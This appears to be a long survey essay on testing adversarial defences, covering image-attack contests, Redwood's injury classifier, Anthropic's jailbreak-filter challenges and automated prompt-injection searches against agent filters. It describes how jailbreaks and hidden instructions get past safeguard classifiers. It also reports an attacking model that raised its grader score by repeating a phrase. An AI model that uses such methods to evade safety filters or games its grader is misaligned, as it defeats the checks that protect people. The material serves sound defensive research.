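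Attack rankings also depended on the scoring rule. The team iwiwi came fourth among the untargeted attacks, but first when an outsider re-scored the results with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack was especially good against strong defences.

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attackers couldn't query the defences, so they prepared images on eight networks of their own and relied on the images fooling others too. An ordinary many-step attack tends to exploit quirks of the networks it is prepared on. TSAIL reduced this by adding up the slopes from earlier steps:

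gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel according to the sign of g. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total, and μ, which TSAIL set to 1, controls how much the earlier steps count. In the untargeted track, this attack fooled defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' fast gradient sign attack.

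TSAIL's defence cleaned each image before classifying it. A network estimated the attacker's changes and subtracted them. The team trained it to make the cleaned image produce nearly the same signals inside a classifier as the unattacked original, instead of matching the original pixel by pixel. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained its contest entry on 14 kinds of attack, most of them many-step attacks prepared on several networks at once. Rival attackers were likely to send similar attacks because they couldn't see the defences.

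Attackers did adapt to some extent during the practice rounds. The fourth-placed defence smoothed images to remove small changes, and during the contest other teams developed smoother changes that fooled defences of this type 50% to 60% of the time. The organisers' baseline was at a disadvantage because, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains, its designers published the network after the first round. Attackers could then use its gradients, which they couldn't do with secret entries. This may partly explain the baseline's 1.9%.

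### What happened to the winners

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the winning method about six months after the contest. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent through the cleaning network and the classifier together. At a limit of 4/255, the smallest in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could make the classifier give any answer they chose. They tested the version the designers had released, not the contest entry, which averaged four networks. Averaging doesn't block gradients, so it probably wouldn't have helped much.

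The designers had claimed only that the defence resisted attackers who didn't know about it, and Athalye and Carlini did not consider that kind of security useful.

The runner-up put random resizing and padding in front of the organisers' baseline network, which raised its average accuracy from 77.3% to 92.4%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later reduced this defence's accuracy to zero by sampling new resizings and paddings at each step of their attack, but they tested it on a network without adversarial training. The contest entry may therefore have kept some robustness from the baseline's adversarial training.

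In both breaks, the attacker had more knowledge than in the contest. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested an attack under conditions closer to the contest's rules. It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against the top three defences and three baselines, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack. One of those baselines was an ordinary network with no defence, so the average overstates how often the attack beat the top defences. Still, a better attack appeared within months, and the contest's averages had not shown how much attacks could improve.

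### Two challenges with secret weights

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran two contests, the *mnist challenge* (2017) and the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), each with a single defender. In each, they published the design and training code of an adversarially trained network but kept its weights secret. Anyone could email them an altered copy of the 10,000 test images, and they replied with the network's answers. They also published a digest of the weights file, a short code computed from its contents. When they released the weights later, anyone could recompute the digest and confirm that nobody had swapped the network.

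After the release, attackers could use gradients, and the group kept a separate leaderboard for them:

| Lowest accuracy | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weights | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| With the weights, organisers' first attacks | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| With the weights, best later attack | 88.00% (2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

Access to the weights immediately lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by 16 points, compared with only about three points for the MNIST network. Keeping the weights secret had made the CIFAR-10 network look much stronger than it was, and the organisers had produced every attack on its black-box leaderboard themselves.

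Later attacks barely lowered these networks' accuracy. Over nearly four years, outsiders listed twelve improved attacks on the MNIST network, which together fooled it on another 162 of the 10,000 digits, or 1.62 percentage points. Attacks listed from January 2019 onwards account for 79 of those digits. The organisers had already lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than all the later attacks combined, by running projected gradient descent from 50 random starts instead of one.

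The leaderboards favoured attacks that beat the previous best, so we can't tell from them how many people tried and failed. That number matters because a defence that ten experts have failed to break deserves more trust than one nobody has examined. The result also applies only to changes within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues showed that altering the background of a digit could defeat a classifier that had withstood changes of up to 0.3.

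### A contest with no size limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. The model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer, and one confident mistake would defeat it.

When attackers may submit any image, no program can check whether an attack is fair, so Brown and colleagues used human judges. An image counted only if every judge agreed on what it showed. Agreement was easier because the task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people rarely confuse. Each team could submit only ten attacks a day because people had to judge them.

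A defence would go through these steps:

1. Its designers release the code, the training code and the trained model.
2. The model classifies at least 80% of a secret set of ordinary pictures correctly, which stops it from declining everything.
3. It withstands every adversarial picture that anyone has already submitted.
4. A review board picks it as a serious contender and puts a small prize on breaking it.
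5. If nobody breaks it within 90 days, it wins half of the total prize money.

The other half was for attackers. The organisers would publish all attacks at the end of each week. Step 4 addresses a problem with the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, which offered no payment to draw attackers to a strong defence. Step 4 also prevents a defence from winning just because nobody has noticed it.

Before the full contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. They expected it to produce "uninteresting defenses" tailored to those attacks, and wanted only to confirm that the task was possible. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of pictures correctly against rotations and shifts, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the other two attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three attacks when allowed to decline a fifth of the pictures.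 According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* page, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest in April 2020.

The full contest seems never to have started. In a December 2025 listing of the project, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the last code change is from September 2020. So the contest with the strictest rules has no winner, and its only perfect score comes from a static test that its organisers considered inadequate.

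### Malware and AI agents

Malware contests don't need to limit the size of an attacker's changes either, because an attack is fair if the altered program still works. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning defence in one such contest. Each defence first had to detect ordinary malware reliably in files that its designers had not seen. Five attackers then tried to get working malware past three defences. They succeeded with 23% of their samples against the winner, 58% against the runner-up and 94% against the organisers' baseline.

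The winning team combined several learned models with checks for files built to mislead a detector, and added a defence that tracks earlier submissions. This tracking can expose an attacker who repeatedly submits slightly altered versions of one file. The 2018 NIPS contest would have disqualified such a defence, since AIcrowd's rules required classifiers to judge each image separately. That requirement makes entries easier to compare, but it excludes a defence that a real service can use.

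The 23% figure is weak evidence of how well the winner's machine learning resists attack. *Against All Odds* acknowledges that most attackers seemed to rely on their knowledge of malware rather than attacking the models systematically, and predicts that attackers will send more systematic queries as detectors improve. A figure from five attackers in one round can't show how the defence would fare against more systematic attacks.

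By 2026, much of the prize money had moved to contests for attacking AI agents, which are language models that browse the web and act for a user. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a $300,000 contest that opened in October, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hide instructions in web pages or forum posts, hoping an agent will read and obey them. The organisers release new scenarios each week, and a person must supervise any agent taking part.

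Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, held in 2024, contestants broke some chatbots within minutes, while the better-guarded ones took many hours but usually no more than about a day. Attacks now take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to compete. When few people can enter a contest, the lack of a winner is weaker evidence that a system is robust. Companies also pay bounties for breaking the filters around their chatbots.

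### Writing text to fool a classifier

People can help train a text classifier as well as test it. They write inputs that fool it, and its designers train it on those inputs and then ask for more. This is adversarial training with people in place of projected gradient descent. People are much slower than programs, but they can judge whether a rewritten sentence still means the same thing, which no norm measures.

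Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tested a classifier of offensive messages in repeated rounds. In each round, people tried to write offensive messages that it would classify as safe, and the researchers retrained it on the ones that succeeded. These messages contained less profanity than existing collections and gave offence through figures of speech, negation or references that require some knowledge of the world. Existing classifiers missed them because they had learned to spot swear words. The retrained classifiers resisted attack better.

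*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers were given a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Other people checked the labels, since the writer could be wrong instead of the model. The researchers collected examples in three rounds, using stronger models in the later ones.

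The checking step is essential in any such project because a newly written sentence has no existing label, and every ambiguous sentence that the check misses counts as a failure of the classifier. In work on images, the attacker starts from a labelled picture and changes it so little that the label still applies.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use this method to make failures extremely rare. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, had one language model continue short pieces of fan fiction and trained a second to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Each input had three sentences of story and one new sentence. They started with 166,210 labelled examples and then ran three kinds of attack, retraining after each:

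- Contractors wrote examples by hand, with a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit an example once the estimated chance of injury fell below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past. This gave 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote examples with the help of software, which gave 4,904.

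The software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, measured by the size of each word's gradient. When a contractor clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements from another language model, ranked by how much they lowered the score. The software searched for effective edits, much as a gradient attack does for images, and the contractor made sure that someone in the story was still injured.

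To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained every classifier on the same number of examples, removing an ordinary one for each adversarial one they added. They then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure:

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

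The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures from each classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The worst from the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training hadn't removed.

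### Time to failure as a measure

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a failure, which distinguishes classifiers that fail easily from those that fail rarely. The usual error rate can't do this because the software accepts only examples that fool the classifier, so every classifier misses 100% of the examples written against it. The time also gives a rough estimate of the effort an attack takes. A contractor working an eight-hour day with the software would find about 37 failures in the original classifier and 18 in the final one.

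The doubling is less impressive when an attacker needs only one failure, because finding it would still take less than half an hour on average. Like robust accuracy, a measured time is an upper bound, since a more skilled attacker or better software can shorten it. The software alone made contractors about one and a half times as fast. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 44-minute average could plausibly be anything from 31 to 67 minutes.

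The measure also depends on what counts as a failure. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the stronger classifiers, while the researchers found clearer cases of injury with the same software because they searched differently. A buyer can learn little about how long it takes to find a serious failure from how long it takes to find any failure. Anyone reporting such a figure should state who the attackers were, what tools and pay they had, and how bad a failure had to be to count.

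A few months after the paper, Ziegler, writing as dmz, gave a much less favourable account of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen well short. They regretted the tone of their first blog post, which gave a misleading impression of how much they had achieved, and added a notice to it.

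After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a passage with an obvious and gruesome death. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance that the passage contained an injury, below even the strict threshold of about 0.2% that the team had chosen for use. A second check found that the classifier had hardly learned from the adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples written with the software as harmless, although most of them contained injuries.

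The team blamed some of this on its own choices. It had used a small model and updated it only once while collecting the software-assisted examples, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. It had also told them to push the score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline cases, even though it wanted the classifier to learn about the worst ones. Because of these flaws, Ziegler didn't regard the project as good evidence that the method itself fails.

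### Do the examples help on ordinary inputs?

Retraining a classifier on attacks could teach it more about its task, which would also reduce its mistakes on ordinary inputs. It could instead teach the classifier to recognise the attackers' habits, which would help only against the same people using the same tricks.

Nie and colleagues have the best evidence that such training can help more widely. They report that models trained on their examples set records on several existing inference tests, which were not designed to fool anyone. The offensive messages that Dinan and colleagues collected also resemble insults made outside any contest, since people often insult each other without swearing.

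Redwood's ordinary test found no such benefit. Among 100,033 new story continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and the four classifiers missed between two and three of them:

| Training examples | Injuries missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2 | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| Plus software-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% |

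This result can't rule out that adversarial training raised or lowered the miss rate. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have halved the failures without the test detecting it. Detecting such a change would take many times more labelled injuries, which is one reason the researchers used attackers. The very low miss rates also depend heavily on the strict threshold. A story generator can try again when the filter blocks a harmless sentence, but blocking a quarter of harmless inputs would be acceptable for few other services.

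Some of the gain carried over from one kind of attack to another. Training on the handwritten examples and paraphrases made the later, software-assisted attack slower, even before the classifier was trained on any examples of it. But the attackers in each round were contractors working on the same task, and the paraphrases came from their earlier examples. Ziegler later suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to flag telltale signs of those attacks.

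The difference between the projects may depend on how much the classifier still had to learn. The inference models made many ordinary mistakes that new examples could correct, whereas Redwood's classifier, at its strict threshold, made almost none that a random sample could reveal. Ziegler's suspicion would be easier to test with attackers who hadn't contributed training examples and didn't know the earlier tricks. If they also needed twice as long, the classifier would have learned something about injuries and not just about the contractors.

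## Testing the filters that guard language models

Redwood's injury classifier is a safeguard classifier, a filter that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. Companies use such filters because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer dangerous requests that it was trained to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several rounds of tests on filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

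### What the filter reads and how it learns

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter made of two language models. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it. The researchers train them like this:

1. They write a "constitution", which lists forbidden kinds of content and permitted ones. For chemistry, the permitted list includes school lab work and the chemistry of cooking.
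2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for the items on both lists.
3. Another model removes any refusals from this material.
4. Software translates and rewords the texts and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and train the classifiers to tell harmful from harmless.

The permitted list helps a classifier catch attacks. Designers set the classifier's threshold so that it blocks only a small, fixed share of harmless messages. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, they have to set the threshold so high that many attacks get through too. Adding examples from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%.

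The output classifier has to judge an unfinished answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates pₜ, the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as any pₜ passes the threshold. What counts is therefore the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues instead train on

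(1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · (highest p so far),

and raise ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Cutting an answer off can still come too late. In a test on about 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, 117 of the shortened answers already contained harmful information.

### Why text is harder to test than pictures

Tests on images usually limit how much an attacker may change each pixel, for example to 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that tests of language model filters have no such natural limit. A filter should block instructions for making a weapon whatever the user typed to get them, so the attacker may submit any text.

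Gradients also help attackers less with text than with images, because they can't change a word gradually, as they can a pixel's brightness. And the usual loss function has no obvious equivalent, since nobody has a formula for how harmful an answer is.

The success of an attack on a language model's filter is a matter of degree. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong class, but an attack on a language model can get past the filter and still produce an answer that is vague, wrong or easy to find elsewhere. Testers have to decide how detailed an answer must be to count as a success, and a person or a program has to grade each one.

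Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, in which one prompting strategy gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Their reasoning is that a person without training would need correct help with many steps and couldn't spot the mistakes. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, and the person completes each one 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If a filter lets full answers through 60% of the time and half-detailed ones otherwise, the chance per step is

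0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

With the filter, all 50 steps succeed about twice in a million tries, compared with about 8 times in a hundred without it. Sharma and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration. It probably overstates the filter's protection, because it doesn't account for the fact that someone who fails at a step can often ask again.

### The prototype and the automated test

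Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They graded each answer with a rubric, a list of details that an unguarded model's answers usually contain. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points as the average answer from the unguarded model.

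The testers worked for more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate is 4,720) and sent in 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and none had more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's level of detail.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product anyone could sell. Testers could also earn their money with half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. The questions varied a lot in difficulty, with only four reports getting past the filter on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

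One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and they didn't count it against the classifiers. That is fair when evaluating the classifiers alone, but a real attacker could have exploited the error too.

The better-known result, a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, comes from a different system, whose smaller classifiers covered only chemical weapons and guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software generated about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. An attempt counted as successful if a single answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including two distinct harmful ones. Some attempts used kinds of attack missing from the training data, and some were aimed at classifier-guarded models in general. But the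 set was fixed, so no attack could adapt to what the filter blocked.

This version was far more practical. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The filter interfered more with chemistry, blocking an extra 3.4% of everyday conversations about the subject and 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, all of them harmless.

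### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants passed them in the last two days, and one of these, a two-person team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's strategy was borderline universal, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some others.

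The figure of 339 counts only people who passed the first level. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four winning entries took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Five days without a winner is about what one would expect if the job takes a skilled person most of a working week. Anthropic also did not announce the cash prizes until the third day.

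After getting seven answers, the winners still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth. So their strategies were not fully universal, and each new question took further work.

Anthropic also argues that the winning answers were worse than an unguarded model's. On average they earned about 70% as many rubric points, and they scored lower on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the second. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore mostly reflect the pass mark, and the same jailbreaks might have produced better answers if participants had kept trying.

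In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In normal use, the company watches for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and it says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a weakness.

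### What changed in the second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, went back to the first design and found that its main weakness was reading the question and the answer separately. Attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The researchers made three changes:

- An exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.
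- A cheap classifier now screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing but doesn't block anyone.
- In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway.

At each token, the probe multiplies the model's internal values a by learned weights w, sums the results and adds a constant b to get a score: z = w · a + b. A high z suggests harmful content. During training, the researchers average z over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't get the text flagged.

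Each label used to train the probe covers a whole exchange, but the beginning of a harmful exchange may be innocent, and ordinary training would penalise a low score there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Low scores early in a harmful exchange then add little to the training error, while a high score anywhere in a harmless one adds a lot. The final decision on a suspicious exchange combines the two classifiers' scores, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's.

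Paid attackers tested four versions, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal attack had to get answers to all eight.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Running cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
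| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. In a month-long shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

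The cost savings are large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. The 198,000 queries turned up one high-risk attack. At the first design's rate, the expected number was about 3.7, and there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. At the rate for two stages without the probe, the expected number was 1.7, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the probe helped. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards over the course of testing.

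The fall in refusals needs a similar correction. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the first design, as rebuilt for this study, had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training data or a different threshold.

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system. But in May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that an automated attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier guarded. The attack reduced the model's capability by less than 5%.

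Jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which had given Anthropic some reassurance. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. They correctly warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduced performance less.

### What testers were allowed to see

Participants in Anthropic's paid programmes could send messages and read replies, and for the prototype they also got a description of the system. Teams from the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies got much more access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received early prototypes, versions of the model with no safeguards, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores.

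Testers could use the scores to tell whether each attempt came closer to succeeding than the last. They could also develop an attack on the unguarded models, then adapt it to stronger and stronger filters.

These teams found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The teams also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

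The two-stage filter had similar results. In the paid programme, nobody got it to let through answers to all eight questions that matched the detail of an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. I would give that footnote more weight than the 569,000 queries in the table, because thousands of hours of testing by people with little access can't replace testing by a few experts with a lot of access.

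### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

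All four filters are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The main attack on them was an automated search. One language model rewrites the hidden text, another rates how close each attempt came, and the program builds on the best ones, for up to 800 queries per task. It could also see the filter's score. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, on simulated office and travel tasks:

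| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard was best at stopping attacks, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard interfered least with ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks. With a different agent, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack always failed even without a filter, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Testing a filter on that agent with only the fixed attack could therefore give a perfect score even if the filter did nothing.

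Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants succeeded on all 29 combinations of task, agent and defence that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%.

That comparison favors people because a combination counted as a success for them if any one person managed it, while the search got a single run. If 100 people each have a 5% chance, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So a crowd is still very good at finding weaknesses, but a typical contestant may not be better than the search.

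The contest's success rates per attempt are even harder to interpret. Against one agent, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the attempts against it probably came from different people, or from attackers who had learned more by then.

### How both sets of results can be right

Nasr and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's classifiers, and three of the four filters they tested are much smaller models trained on known attacks. That may explain part of the difference. But even the same filter could do badly in one kind of test and well in the other.

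A prompt injection has to work on only one task, and the attacker can write a new one for the next task, while a universal jailbreak has to work on every question. If a strategy had an independent 60% chance of working on each of eight questions, it would succeed on all eight less than 2% of the time. Real chances aren't independent, since a strategy that works on one question is more likely to work on another, but a filter can still fail on many individual questions and pass the universal test.

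The attackers also had different access and budgets. The search received the filter's score after every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Anthropic is asking how much time and skill breaking it takes, and whether the company can notice and respond before the attacker finishes. That is a reasonable question for a product that people reach only through the company's servers. A filter that takes 50 hours to beat is a real obstacle to someone working alone, as long as nobody publishes the result.

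The automated attack reported in May 2026 weakens this argument for the filters. Once software can do the searching, hours of skilled human work are no longer a good measure of how hard the filters are to break. The remaining protection is the company's ability to detect a search in progress, which none of these tests measured.

### When the grader is wrong

All of these tests depend on grading, which a language model usually does. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. Automatic graders are worse than people at recognising harm, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Attackers can also fool the graders. Finally, the graders' mistakes may match those of the filter they are supposed to check.

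The last problem is that a grader can miss the same harmful answers as the filter it is testing. Suppose attacks produce 100 harmful answers, and the grader recognises 80 of them. A filter built from a similar model blocks the same 80. The grader marks the other 20 as harmless, so the filter gets a perfect score even though a fifth of the harmful answers got through. Anthropic's classifiers and the grader in its public challenge are both versions of Claude, so this could have happened there, though comparing answers with an unguarded model's should reduce the risk.

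Graders can also make a filter look worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers of the prototype had mainly exploited the rubric. Some asked milder questions, and some got very long answers that earned points through their length. When the researchers ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% of the answers counted as harmful, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were in place. The filter helped, but most of those prompts would have failed without it.

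An automated attacker will exploit a bad grader much faster than a person would. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Checking the grader's verdicts matters most when successes are rare. If one attempt in 10,000 really works and the grader wrongly passes one in 1,000, 100,000 attempts produce about 10 real successes and 100 false ones. In the public challenge, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of all results, but just four entrants passed all eight levels, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short.

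### Whether anyone can measure progress

Rando and colleagues think research on attacking and defending language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. Researchers haven't solved even the well-defined problem of small changes to pictures. They are now working on problems that have no agreed limits or exact definition of success, and they have weaker tools for finding the worst case.

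Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that researchers have moved on from toy problems to ones that matter. Another is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since a model only has to avoid certain answers. They respond that people can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, so "never give this answer" is hard even to define. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but distinguish this from holding up against the best attack.

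Part of Rando and colleagues' argument is now out of date. They wrote in early 2025 that people still found better attacks than software did, which left defenders without a strong automatic test. Later that year, the search by Nasr and colleagues did nearly as well as the best individual contestant, and the May 2026 attack on Anthropic's filters was automatic, so defenders now have better tools for finding failures than Rando's group expected.

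Evaluating these filters is still difficult. One recommendation is to work on smaller problems with exact definitions, and Anthropic's tests partly do this, with a fixed list of questions and a stated pass mark. But the company has to keep much of the material private because publishing the rubrics would reveal details about weapons. It also keeps changing the filters, so an outsider who gets a different result six months later can't easily tell whether the attack has improved or the filter has changed.

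## Handing the attack to AI agents

An AI agent can design an adaptive attack much as a person does, by reading a defence's code, writing an attack, running it and revising it. The agent consists of a language model and tools for opening files and for writing and running programs. After each action, the model receives the output, such as an error message or the classifier's accuracy under attack, and picks its next action. Unlike AutoAttack, which runs the same code on every defence, an agent can write new code for each one. It can also attack the many defences that no expert has had a reason to study.

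### Agents against published defences

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested agents on 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Most came from real research code, which they collected like this:

1. They gathered nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large online archive over ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples.
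2. GPT-4o, a language model, narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defence.
3. The researchers chose 211 by hand. Each had public code and differed enough from the others to need its own attack.
4. They tried to run the code. Most of it still failed after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations.

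The other 24 implementations come from a Google self-study course, whose designers had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

The agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each one, and returns altered images. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy, so a classifier with 90% clean accuracy is broken if its robust accuracy falls below 45%. Some defences may never meet that definition. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps just over half its clean accuracy under attack, so it would not count as broken. The benchmark includes few versions of adversarial training, but an agent may fail to break one of them without having made a mistake.

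Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%), but only six of the 51 research implementations. The paper gives the rate for research implementations as 13%, though one caption counts nine breaks, or 17%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research implementations (21%), but only 13 of the exercises (54%). With so few defences, luck could explain why each model did better than the other on one set, but the gap between exercises and research code is too large to be luck.

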